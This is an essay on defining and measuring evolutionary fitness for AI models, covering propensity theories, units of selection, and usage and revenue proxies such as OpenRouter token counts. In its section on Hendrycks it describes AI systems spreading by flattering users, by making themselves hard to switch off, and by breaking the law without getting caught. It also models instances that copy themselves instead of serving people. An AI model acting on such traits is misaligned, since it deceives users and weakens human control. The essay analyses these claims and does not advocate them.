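# Defining and measuring fitness for AI models and agents

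## What fitness means and why it must be defined for AI

In evolutionary biology, fitness measures how successfully an organism, or a type of organism, leaves descendants. Biologists use it to explain why some types become common while others disappear. Several writers have applied the idea to AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and similar products, because people copy, run, modify and imitate some models far more than others. Biologists still disagree about how to define fitness precisely, and for AI models even what counts as a descendant is unsettled. Fitness could be measured by running copies, usage, revenue, downloads or the number of new models built from an old one, and these measures can easily rank models differently.

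### Natural selection and its three conditions

Natural selection is the process by which types that leave more offspring become more common. Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three principles hold, a population will evolve. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) calls this list perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process, but also offers two formulations of its own.

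Fitness describes how types differ in reproduction. Variation ensures that there are types to compare, and heredity ensures that advantages are passed on, but neither shows which type will spread or how fast.

Nothing on the list mentions genes. Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, cultural inheritance included, so long as parents and offspring resemble each other in the right way. Nor do the individuals have to fight over anything scarce: two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat are under selection if one divides faster. His starkest case is a test tube of RNA molecules and a copying enzyme. With a chemical in the tube that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Start with one molecule of each and, if the ingredients hold out, twenty minutes gives about 29 ordinary molecules and 1,024 mutants.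 Take the chemical away and both double every minute, so the mutant has no advantage at all. A fitness value therefore belongs to a type in an environment. (For an AI model the environment would include prices, rival products, available hardware and the law.)

### Expected and realised, absolute and relative, individual and trait

An individual's expected fitness is the average number of offspring it would leave, taken over everything that might happen to it. Its realised fitness is the number it actually leaves, which depends partly on luck. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2001) describes an organism with a 50% chance of no offspring, a 25% chance of one, and a 12.5% chance each of two and three. Its expected fitness is 0.875, although its realised fitness must be a whole number.

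Expected and realised fitness can differ widely. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) discusses a classic result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. It concerns a new mutant with an expected 1 + *s* offspring in a stable population where everyone else's expected number is 1. If *s* is small and offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the mutant's line escapes early extinction with a probability of only about 2*s*. So a type with a 5% advantage, starting from a single individual, dies out about nine times in ten. Anyone who looked only at realised fitness would usually conclude that it was a bad type.

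Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring per individual over one full life cycle. Relative fitness compares that number with the rest of the population. If a type makes up a proportion $p$ of the population and has fitness $w$, and the population average is $\bar{w}$, its expected proportion in the next generation is

$$p' = p\,\frac{w}{\bar{w}}$$

Suppose a population holds 500 individuals of type A, with absolute fitness 0.9, and 500 of type B, with 0.6. The next generation has 450 As and 300 Bs. The average fitness is 0.75, so A's relative fitness is 1.2, and its share rises from 50% to 60% even though its numbers fall. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, a study of how well genetic data predict the effects of climate change, warns conservationists that a genotype can gain on its rivals while all of them decline. AI has mostly had the reverse problem. In a growing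 market nearly every model's usage rises, so a rising count doesn't show that a model is gaining on its rivals.

Whether to use absolute or relative fitness depends on the question. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* treats absolute fitness as a property of one genotype, useful for questions about extinction, and relative fitness as a property of two, useful for asking which will take over. Smith and colleagues note that relative fitness values from different populations are not comparable. This matters for AI because a relative fitness of 1.2 among coding assistants cannot be compared with one of 1.2 among image generators.

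Both individuals and traits can have fitness, and evolutionary theory is more concerned with traits, such as the fins of tuna, than with any particular tuna. On the usual account, which Sober gives, the fitness of a trait is the average fitness of the individuals that have it. Suppose two models that flatter their users have expected offspring of 5 and 1, and two blunt models have 3 and 1. The averages are 3 and 2, so flattery is the fitter trait, even though one of the flattering models is less fit than the better blunt model. The averages do not show that flattery is the reason for the difference, since the flattering models might also be cheaper.

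### The circularity objection and the propensity reply

If the fittest are simply those that survive and reproduce, Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive, which cannot be false and so explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* observes that biologists have often made the problem worse by defining fitness this way. In 1968, for example, C. H. Waddington wrote that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". The same problem arises for AI if we define a model's fitness as its downloads, because the fittest models then have the most downloads by definition.

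In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave the reply that most of their colleagues came to accept (Robert Brandon had proposed something similar a year earlier). They took fitness to be a propensity, meaning a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring, which an organism has because of its traits and surroundings. An organism can be very fit and die without offspring, just as a glass can be fragile and never be dropped. Similarly, if two copies of the same model are doing identical work on identical machines and one machine loses power, only one copy keeps running, even though both were equally fit. On this reading, "the fitter type will probably leave more descendants" links a disposition to its usual effect, which can fail to appear.

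That deals with the logic, but someone still has to measure the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where two types reproduced at a ratio of 7 to 3 in past counts but equally in the next generation. The even result may be due to drift, which is what biologists call change by chance, or the 7 to 3 ratio may itself have been a fluke. If counts are the only evidence about fitness, we can only settle the matter with earlier counts, which are open to the same doubt. To avoid this regress, we need a reason to expect one type to do better that doesn't come from counting offspring. For example, the RNA mutant resists the chemical, and an AI model might answer at half the price of its rivals. Without such a reason, a fitness estimate for an AI model only summarizes its past popularity.

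### Why one expected number is not enough

The main difficulty with the propensity reply is specifying what the disposition is to do. The natural answer is to produce offspring, measured by their expected number, but this measure sometimes predicts the wrong result.

Sober starts with four individuals, two of type A and two of type B. Each A always leaves two offspring. The Bs either all leave one or all leave three, with equal probability, so they also average two. The next generation has four As and either two or six Bs. A's share is then 4/6 or 4/10, which average 0.533 (Sober prints 0.535). The expected share of the type with less variable offspring numbers can therefore rise even when both types start with equal shares and have the same expected number of offspring.

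B's share is the number of Bs divided by the total, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Extra Bs in a good generation also increase the total, so they raise B's share by less than the same number of missing Bs lowers it in a bad generation.

In that example all the Bs do well or badly together, as they would under changing conditions. Sober's next case is harder for Mills and Beatty to accommodate. Each individual of a third type, C, tosses its own coin to decide between one offspring and three. Against two As, two Cs again average two offspring each, and A's expected share again rises above half, though by less than before, to about 0.517. C's disadvantage shrinks as the population grows. In a model by the geneticist John Gillespie, the fitness of a type in this situation is roughly its mean number of offspring minus $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$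 is the variance in offspring number and $N$ is the size of the whole population. Sober concludes that fitness in such cases cannot be a propensity of the organism, since it depends partly on population size, which may have no effect on how any individual breeds.

Philosophers have tried several repairs. Brandon subtracted "some function" of the variance from the expected number of offspring, with the function to be filled in case by case. One objection is that this is a template for definitions rather than a definition. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey measured fitness by how all the lines of descent an individual might found would grow over an unlimited number of generations. By their measure, an organism that always leaves one offspring is fitter than one that leaves none or two with equal probability, because the second organism's line is bound to die out eventually. Millstein (2016), in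 *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity view and defines fitness relative to a particular environment, a particular population and a stated number of generations.

The lack of a single true definition is less of a problem for someone who wants to measure fitness. Smith and colleagues argue that modellers start from short-term rates of birth, death and growth and work out longer-term results from them, and that even in a very simple model no single number captures evolutionary success. An analyst should therefore state which number they are using. For AI models, a sensible definition of fitness is the expected contribution of an individual or type to later generations *under a stated way of counting offspring*. Quantities such as downloads and revenue are then fitness proxies, which people can observe and which may or may not track fitness itself.

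### Some AI vocabulary

A modern AI model is a large neural network. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that determine how the network responds to an input, so copying the weights copies the model. A fine-tune is a version of a model with weights adjusted by further training, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. An agent is a model together with software that lets it pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, so that the new model picks up the existing one's behaviour, typically without copying any of its weights.

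A running copy is one instance of a model that is active on some hardware. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, and the provider does not publish the weights. Anyone may download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A derivative model is made from another model's weights by fine-tuning or compressing that model, merging it with another, or adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights).

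### Hendrycks's claim

The question matters in practice because AI systems may come to evolve by natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that Lewontin's conditions will hold for AI. Many developers will build many different agents. New agents will resemble old ones because people copy and imitate them, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some agents will spread more than others. Hendrycks equates an AI system's fitness with its "degree of propagation".

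Hendrycks argues that harmful traits can raise an AI's fitness, as good ones can. Being useful helps a product spread, but so does appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. A company is more likely to keep a system whose removal would disrupt its daily operations than one it can easily switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so it may perform better. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it increases an agent's own propagation at others' expense, regardless of intent. He expects competition between companies and between states to reward such behaviour until the most influential AIs are selfish.

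Hendrycks supports this with reasoning and analogy, using web browsers as his longest worked case, and he labels his scenario speculative. This is enough to show that a harmful trait *could* help an AI model propagate. Whether such traits do so among the models people actually use is a question about trait fitness, and answering it would require counts. His wording also comes close to the old circular definition of fitness when he writes that an AI that does not preserve itself will "by definition" be less likely to propagate. The claim about off-switches is interesting because it isn't true by definition and could turn out false, since people may keep and copy a perfectly docile model that they like.

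"Degree of propagation" also leaves open what is propagating. In Hendrycks's browser example, users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on Chrome's underlying technology. He counts this as a success for Chrome because even its bitterest rivals now imitate it. But if propagation is measured by number of users, everyone on Edge is someone Chrome failed to win. The same ambiguity will arise whenever one company distils or imitates another's model.

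The choice of period matters as much. Consider two models with invented figures:

| | Model P (hosted) | Model Q (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies, January | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Running copies, February | 15,000 | 2,200 |
| Running copies, December | 0 (provider retired it) | 1,500 |
| Derivative models by December | 0 | 300 |

Over one month, P is fitter when measured by running copies, because it grew by 50% and Q by 10%. Over the year, Q is fitter by either measure. Hendrycks also writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, but that figure means little without a definition of a generation.

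Who does the counting also matters. P's provider could get the 10,000 from its own records, but it has no duty to disclose the figure. Nobody can know Q's 2,000, because people run open-weight models on their own machines. A site that distributes Q can count downloads, but that is a different quantity.

Later papers fill the gap in different ways. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats performance in AI as the counterpart of reproductive fitness in biology. This differs from Hendrycks's account, because an excellent but expensive model may spread less than a mediocre cheap one. It also excludes by definition the case he worries about, in which a model spreads by seeming better than it is. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) measures fitness as expected log growth, so the log of the ratio between two types' numbers changes each generation, on average, by the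 difference in their fitness. This measure correctly ranks Sober's steady type above his variable one (0.69 against 0.55). *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) has humans control the fitness of AIs, though whether people breed AI or only watch it evolve is disputed.

Fitness is clearly defined for AI only in the laboratory. No one has written a fitness rule for the models that companies sell and the public downloads. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, small networks copy themselves under a rule that the experimenters wrote in advance. A network's accuracy on a classification task sets its fertility, and copying errors leave some of its offspring unable to function. A network expected to have two offspring, 90% of them viable, has a fitness of 1.8.

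Measuring the fitness of AI models and agents requires explicit choices, some of which must come before others. The analyst first decides what counts as an individual and what counts as its offspring, because every later number depends on this. The analyst then gathers data on running copies, usage and revenue for hosted models, and on downloads and derivative models for open-weight ones. The count must cover several generations, since early success and lasting success can differ. This requires estimating how long a generation lasts and how large the population is, and recording which models belong to which lineage (an ancestor and everything descended from it). The analyst can then ask how much of an observed change is due to selection and how much is due to chance, bias in copying, or developers' deliberate design. The last step is to estimate how strong the selection is and how many generations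 it would need to make a noticeable difference.

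## Choosing what counts as an individual and as an offspring

Botanists have long had trouble counting plants that clone themselves. A stand of sassafras trees can look like hundreds of separate plants even though many of the stems have the same genes. *The plant body as a network of semi-autonomous agents* distinguishes the genet, which is everything that grew from one fertilised egg, from the ramet, a part that can live on its own. In one hectare of forest, *Long‐term demography and spatial genetic structure* found 31 sassafras genets. Sixteen had a single stem and the others had between 2 and 102, for a total of about 370 stems based on the study's ratio of genets to stems. A genet that grows from 50 stems to 100 has left 50 offspring if we count ramets and none if we count genets. *The use of Hardy–Weinberg Equilibrium in clonal plant systems* found that some studies include every stem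 they sample, some include one stem per genotype, and a few report both.

AI models have more levels than plants do. One set of weights can run as thousands of copies, under hundreds of different system prompts, while its developer reuses the training recipe for the next model. Any fitness value depends on which of these is the individual and what counts as its offspring. There are four main options:

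| Individual | Offspring | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy, or a fixed amount of compute | Copies running in the next period | Which models are taking over the available hardware? |
| Distinct set of weights | Derivative models | Which models do people build on? |
| Design | Later versions that reuse it | Which methods and traits last? |
| Agent configuration | Altered copies of the prompt or software | Which ways of setting up a model spread? |

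### Running copies and compute

Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* defines an AI individual as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Population size therefore measures compute, not the number of running copies, so 1,000 copies of a model that needs eight times as much compute as the reference model count as 8,000 individuals. An individual's offspring are the instances that continue into the next cycle of training and deployment. An instance earns revenue and attention, which bring in the money for more instances.

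Measuring a model's population by the compute it uses makes sense because models compete for hardware. It also puts models of very different sizes on one scale. The drawback is that efficiency gains count as a decline in population. If engineers halve the compute that a model needs while its traffic stays the same, its population halves, even though users notice no change. Counting copies avoids this problem, but then a tiny model on a phone counts as much as one that fills a rack of servers.

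Both numbers can also jump for reasons that have little to do with a model's success. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes how OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem in September 2026. The agents reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 formalising and checking it. A census during those few days would have included 10,000 copies that might not have existed a week later. Averaging over a month or more reduces the effect of such short runs.

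It is also unclear whether 10,000 agents working on one task are 10,000 individuals or one, and the answer can change which behaviour selection favours. In Lo and Zhao's model, each instance either serves people, which reduces how much it reproduces, or only copies itself. Occasionally a failure strikes every instance in a lineage, and people then restore the ones that served them. In one example, failures occur in 5% of generations. In a normal generation, an instance leaves 1.8 offspring if it serves people and 2 if it doesn't. After a failure, it leaves one if it served and none if it didn't.

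If instances choose independently, a lineage does best when half of them serve. Its expected log growth is then about 0.575 per generation, compared with 0.558 if they all serve, because the half that don't serve grow faster in normal times. If the whole lineage instead acts on a single coin toss each generation, it will eventually choose not to serve in a generation when a failure comes, and it will die out, so it does best by always serving. The best policy therefore depends on whether the individual is an instance or, in effect, the whole lineage.

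A more basic limitation of counting copies is that copying doesn't produce new kinds of model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that copying a weight file is exact, so a model that reproduces only in this way has no variation and cannot evolve. A count of running copies can therefore show which existing model is spreading, but not how new kinds of model arise.

### Sets of weights

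Offspring can come from changes to the weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each whole trained model, with its weights frozen at deployment, as an organism. Models reproduce when people fine-tune them, distil them or train a next generation from them. The training run counts as development, like the growth of an embryo. This distinction is useful because a developer may save hundreds of snapshots during one run, and on this view they are stages in the life of one individual rather than separate offspring.

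This option lets us see both variation and descent, because altering a set of weights produces a new type with a known parent. For open-weight models, much of this parentage is public. However, the number of derivatives does not measure use, since a fine-tune that nobody runs counts as much as one with a million users. The number also depends heavily on access. Hosted models have few derivatives mainly because outsiders cannot get their weights. Comparing two open-weight models this way is reasonable, but comparing a hosted model with an open-weight one mostly measures the difference in their release policies.

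*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* is also cautious about applying its theory to commercial models. The mathematics assumes that a model's fitness doesn't depend on which rivals are present, and that the tasks people want done stay roughly the same over the period studied. These assumptions are more plausible for small experimental populations than for the chatbot market.

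Offspring should count only if they work. Hintze defines fitness as the mean number of *viable* offspring. He built tiny language models that each write a short program, which then trains the next model. In one line of descent, he sampled 20 programs from the model in each of three generations. Only 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies, and the rest all contained errors that broke them. Counting every program would have given a fitness of 20 instead of about 14. For ordinary models, the count should similarly leave out derivatives that fail to load or produce gibberish.

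### Designs and their successors

Companies often train a new model from scratch, without using the old model's weights. If we define individuals as sets of weights, the old model then has no offspring. But the company may reuse the old model's architecture, training data, methods and even personality. To count this kind of inheritance, we can treat the design as the individual and later versions that draw on it as its offspring. By this definition, a model that failed commercially can still be very fit if its developer used its training method in every later model. Methods also spread between companies, so competitors' models can add to its fitness.

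It is hard to decide how much one model must influence another to count as its parent. Nearly every language model draws in some way on nearly every earlier one, so without a strict rule the oldest designs will always have the highest fitness.

Helping to build a model is different from passing traits on to it, so a successor should count as offspring only if the analyst can name something it took from the parent, such as a dataset, a component or a habit of behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the 1,791-byte program that founded Hintze's line of tiny models. But each of them is a network with about 1.2 million parameters that only recites its own source code, and it is hard to find anything in it that came from Opus 5.5. As offspring of Opus 5.5, they fail Lewontin's third condition, that offspring resemble their parents. A model's work on other models is worth recording as a separate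 figure.

This becomes more important as AI systems do more of the designing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models programs that design their own successors, and notes that an advanced AI's descendants may have little in common with it after a single generation. If so, we can infer little about a design's successors from its success, even if we know exactly which system built which.

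Successor counts are the hardest to get, because companies rarely disclose what went into a new model. They are most useful to people inside the company, or to outsiders studying a trait they can test in each version, such as flattery.

### Agent configurations

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) defines an agent as a frozen model plus a harness, the software and instructions around the model. In the paper, a parent is an agent that an algorithm selects for modification, and its offspring are the same model with altered harnesses.

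*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which only the system prompts evolved. In each run, 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model rewrite its prompt for the replacement. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined agents for wrong answers, but fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged them for every token (a small chunk of text) they produced. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all 20 agents at the end descended from a single founder.

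None of this would show up under the other options, because counting sets of weights would give one model throughout and counting running copies would give 20 agents in every round. Treating the configuration as the individual suits questions about fast changes in behaviour, because rewriting a prompt takes seconds and retraining a large model can take months.

However, a prompt's success depends on the model it runs on, so a prompt that works well with one model may do badly with its replacement. Outside experiments, researchers also mostly have to guess which prompts descend from which, because companies keep most of their prompts private and people rewrite prompts without recording the changes.

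Even in an experiment, an agent's number of children may depend as much on the search rule as on the agent itself. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write mathematical proofs and improve by modifying themselves. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score divided by one plus the number of children it already has. An agent with a score of 0.6 and five children has the same chance as one with a score of 0.1 and no children. The rule stops one lineage from taking over, which is sensible for a search, but it also makes child counts understate the lead of the best agents.

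### Three models and three rankings

The choice between these options can reverse a ranking. In an invented example covering one year, model R is a popular hosted assistant, S is a small open-weight model, and T is an expensive hosted model for researchers.

| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies, January | 40,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Running copies, December | 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
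| Growth in running copies | 2.5 times | 2 times | 0.5 times |
| Derivative models | 3 | 240 | 20 |
| Successor versions | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Counting running copies makes R the fittest, then S, then T. Counting derivative models gives the order S, T, R. Counting successors gives T, S, R, the reverse of the first ranking. T lost half its copies because it cost too much, but four later models reuse its training method.

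Measuring compute instead of copies can change the order again. Suppose that during the year R's engineers halved the compute each copy needs. If each copy used one quantum in January, R's compute grew from 40,000 quanta to 50,000, a factor of 1.25. If S's compute per copy stayed the same, its total compute still doubled, which puts S ahead of R.

All these figures can be correct at once. T is failing in the competition for hardware, but it may be the most important of the three as a source of the habits future users will encounter. The numbers cannot be added together, because a running copy and a successor version are different kinds of thing. They all cover one calendar year, which may be many generations of prompts but less than one generation of designs.

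### Merges, students, compressed files and stored weights

Some models don't fit neatly into any of these schemes. The analyst needs a rule for each such case before counting, because otherwise they may be tempted to pick the rule that gives the answer they expect.

A merged model combines the weights of several parents. We could give every parent full credit for it, or split one unit of credit between them. Suppose model A has 6 fine-tunes, while model B has none but is one of four parents in 20 merges. B has 20 offspring with full credit, which is more than A, but only 5 if credit is split equally. To measure fitness, we should split credit in the proportions given in the merge recipe, or equally if the recipe is unpublished. The credits then add up to the number of new models. With full credit, each four-parent merge adds four offspring to a population that has grown by one, which inflates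 the average fitness in the formula for changing shares. Full credit is better for other questions, such as how many models might carry a flaw that began in B.

Distillation is harder to classify as reproduction, because a student learns from its teacher's outputs and usually has none of its weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* lists both distillation and fine-tuning as reproduction, but Hintze's results are a reason to treat them separately. He trained a child model on samples from its parent, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The child reproduced almost exactly the program it was supposed to inherit, but it learned only part of its parent's other knowledge.

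A workable rule is to count a student model as a successor of its teacher, not a derivative. If the student began from existing weights, it also counts as a derivative of the model that supplied them. So if someone trains S further on the outputs of T, the resulting model is a derivative of S and a successor of T. Several teachers can share the credit according to how many training examples each one supplied. A teacher should get no credit if the student's behaviour is no closer to the teacher's than it was before training, because the student has inherited nothing.

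People often re-upload a model in compressed form, with each weight stored less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The result is a derivative model in the broad sense, but it is meant to behave like the original, and a dozen people may upload nearly identical versions. A re-upload, compressed or not, should therefore not count as an offspring when measuring fitness. Its running copies and fine-tunes should be counted as those of the original. The exception is when compression has changed the behaviour under study, for instance by making the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The compressed version is then a new type and counts as an offspring.

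These rules can considerably reduce a model's offspring count. Suppose S's 240 derivatives are 150 compressed re-uploads, 60 fine-tunes and 30 merges with three parents each. The re-uploads don't count and each merge counts as a third, so S has 60 + 10 = 70 offspring. If T's 20 derivatives are all fine-tunes, S has 3.5 times as many offspring as T, rather than 12 times as many.

Weights stored on disk but not running are like seeds in the soil. They leave no offspring while they stay there, but someone could run them or build on them later. They should score zero for reproduction but remain on the list of possible parents.

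### Retirement and preservation

Retired models show why survival and reproduction should be recorded separately. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, before retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026. During the August withdrawal, software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs call a model. Anyone tracking only ChatGPT would have recorded a death, a birth and a second death, although the same model had existed throughout. A model's return to service is therefore an increase in its running copies and should not count as a new offspring of any kind.

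Häggström's *On model weight preservation* reports that on November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still retires models from service. Its *Model deprecations* page explains that this frees capacity for new models, and the company has also said that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number. Retiring a model therefore makes room for running copies of other models, while its weights survive.

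A "retired" model may also still be running. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3 became the company's first model to go through its full retirement process on January 5, 2026. Paying users could still talk to it in Anthropic's app afterwards. Analysts should check where a model is still available before they enter a zero.

Some models of evolution count survival as reproduction, which makes the two easy to confuse. Lo and Zhao define offspring as the instances carried into the next cycle, so a copy that keeps running counts as one offspring. This is harmless for running copies, which providers start and stop all day as traffic changes, because all that matters is whether the total grows. It would be misleading for stored weights, because an archived model would have a fitness of exactly 1 in every period and would look fitter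 than a working model whose use was slowly falling.

Preservation of this kind also cannot favour one released model over another. Anthropic's promise covers all its public models, popular or not, so their weights are equally likely to survive, which leaves no difference in survival for selection to act on. A company that kept only its popular models would create such a difference.

Archiving a retired model's weights can still raise its expected fitness a little, because the model might be run again. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again. If a retired model has a 5% chance of returning next year with 10,000 running copies, its expected number of copies is 500, although the most likely number by far is zero. If its developer had deleted the weights, the expected number would also be zero.

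## Measuring hosted models by running copies, usage and revenue

Only a hosted model's provider knows how many copies of it are running, and providers rarely publish the number. Outsiders have to estimate it from requests, revenue and compute, because users' requests need compute, revenue pays for that compute, and the compute runs the copies. Each of these relationships offers at least one proxy for fitness, but each can fail to hold.

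| Link | What outsiders can observe | Who publishes it, and for what | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users send requests | Weekly users, requests, tokens | Developers, for the whole company; routing services, by model | A few customers or programs send most of the traffic |
| Requests need compute | Prices, response speed | Developers and independent testers, by model | Stored inputs, better software, better chips |
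| Revenue pays for compute | Revenue run rates, spending on routing services | Developers and the press, for the whole company; routing services, partly by model | Free use, discounts, investors' money, shared accounts |
| Compute runs copies | Agents at work at the same time | Developers, for the whole company or one experiment | Brief peaks, many users sharing one copy |

### Converting tokens into copies

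Suppose a model produces 1 trillion output tokens in a 30-day month, and each stream (a single response in progress) runs at 50 tokens a second. The month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the average number of streams running at any moment is

$$\frac{10^{12}}{50 \times 2{,}592{,}000} \approx 7{,}700$$

If the provider charges $10 per million output tokens, it takes in $10 million that month. If it then halves the price and traffic stays the same, revenue falls to $5 million, but the model still needs 7,700 streams. The fitness value for this change would be 0.5 if measured by revenue and 1 if measured by running copies.

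One running copy can usually handle many streams, because a server generates many responses at once from one loaded set of weights. If each copy handles 50 streams, the model needs only about 154 copies. At 100 tokens a second, the same output takes half as many streams. Either streams or copies will do as the unit, but an analyst comparing two months should hold the speed and the number of streams per copy fixed. Otherwise an engineering improvement will look like a fall in population.

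Such improvements are frequent. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI cut the cost of serving its models by 20% using software that one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped improve, so the same budget buys 25% more output. OpenAI also says that its first custom chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems it tested, so an estimate of running copies based on a data centre's electricity supply could be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

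### Users, tokens and spending

User counts are the easiest figures to find and the least useful for comparing models. OpenAI says its products have more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, but these figures cover every model the company offers. Someone who asks one question a week counts as much as a programmer who runs ten agents all day. Usage can also grow while the number of users stays constant. OpenAI found that individual account holders' daily use was about 50% higher six months after they joined than in their first month.

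For figures by model, outsiders mostly depend on routing services, which let software developers reach many companies' models through one account. The best known is OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) counts input and output tokens together and leaves out requests that customers keep private. It ranks variants of a model separately, including free ones. These are some of the leading models in a week of late October 2026, from OpenRouter:

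| Model | Tokens in the week | Change from the week before |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 35.4 trillion | +382% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.4 trillion | −41% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 13.8 trillion | +15% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (free) | 12.6 trillion | over +999% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9.0 trillion | +44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.2 trillion | +27% |

The first two rows are versions of the same model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Usage is rising steeply for one and falling steeply for the other, while their combined usage grew by about 43%, from 36.8 trillion to 52.8 trillion tokens. The analyst has to decide beforehand whether to count a dated update as a new individual.

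Shares are more informative than totals because the whole service is growing so fast. In OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, OpenRouter's head of insights, Peter Walker, reports that weekly traffic rose from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026. A model whose usage grew a hundredfold over that period would have lost more than two thirds of its share. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* gives a total of 172 trillion for the week of October 5 to 11, of which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 41 trillion, or 24%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 5 trillion, or 3%. (A later section turns changes in such shares into a selection coefficient.)

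The figure of 172 trillion tokens covers only the traffic on OpenRouter, though Global Times calls it the worldwide total. It leaves out everything customers send directly to a developer's own API.

OpenRouter's totals also can't go straight into the formula for copies, because they include input tokens as well as output. At 50 tokens a second, DeepSeek's 41 trillion tokens in a week would mean about 1.36 million streams, but only 68,000 if 5% of those tokens were output. Reading input also takes compute, but usually much less per token, and a provider can store input it has already processed and reuse it with little compute, which is called caching. Agents benefit most from caching because they resend the same long context at every step. Walker reports that 88% of agent traffic is cached for newly launched models, compared with 55% for models launched in spring 2025. Two models with the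 same token count may therefore need very different amounts of hardware.

It is also doubtful that OpenRouter's customers resemble other users. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, call the service "a representative lens" on usage because of its scale and diversity. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a large sample can still be unrepresentative. The data company YipitData thinks OpenRouter's users are probably price-sensitive, and reports that they have moved to cheaper models much faster than other customers.

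Spending data from a second routing service support the sceptical view. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, Anthropic received 64% of spending on the AI Gateway of the web-hosting company Vercel in August 2026. On OpenRouter, Anthropic and OpenAI were receiving roughly equal amounts of spending by September, and open-weight models received 26% of the total, so Anthropic's share was at most about 37%. The slight difference in months is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because Anthropic's share on Vercel had been at least 61% every month since December. Each service's ranking describes that service's customers, so a claim about the whole market should hold on both.

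Tokens and spending can also give opposite rankings on the same service. Open-weight models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens but received 26% of spending. On Vercel in August, they handled 56% of tokens and received 14% of spending. These figures imply that the average token from a closed model cost about four times as much as one from an open-weight model on OpenRouter, and nearly eight times as much on Vercel. Shares of tokens and spending can also differ widely among one company's models. In the first half of September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 27% of OpenAI's tokens on Vercel and 71% of its income there.

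Token counts overstate the compute used by small models, which need less hardware per token, and spending overstates the compute used by models with high profit margins. An analyst who has chosen compute as the unit should therefore report both. If a model gains share in both tokens and spending, its share of compute is probably growing too. If it gains in only one, it is uncertain whether its share of compute is rising or falling without cost figures from the provider.

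### Agents inside the laboratories

AI developers also run large numbers of agents for their own research. These agents never appear on a routing service, and no customer pays for them, so a measure based on sales would miss them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values their work at the prices customers would pay. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of this work a day, up 62% from September, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

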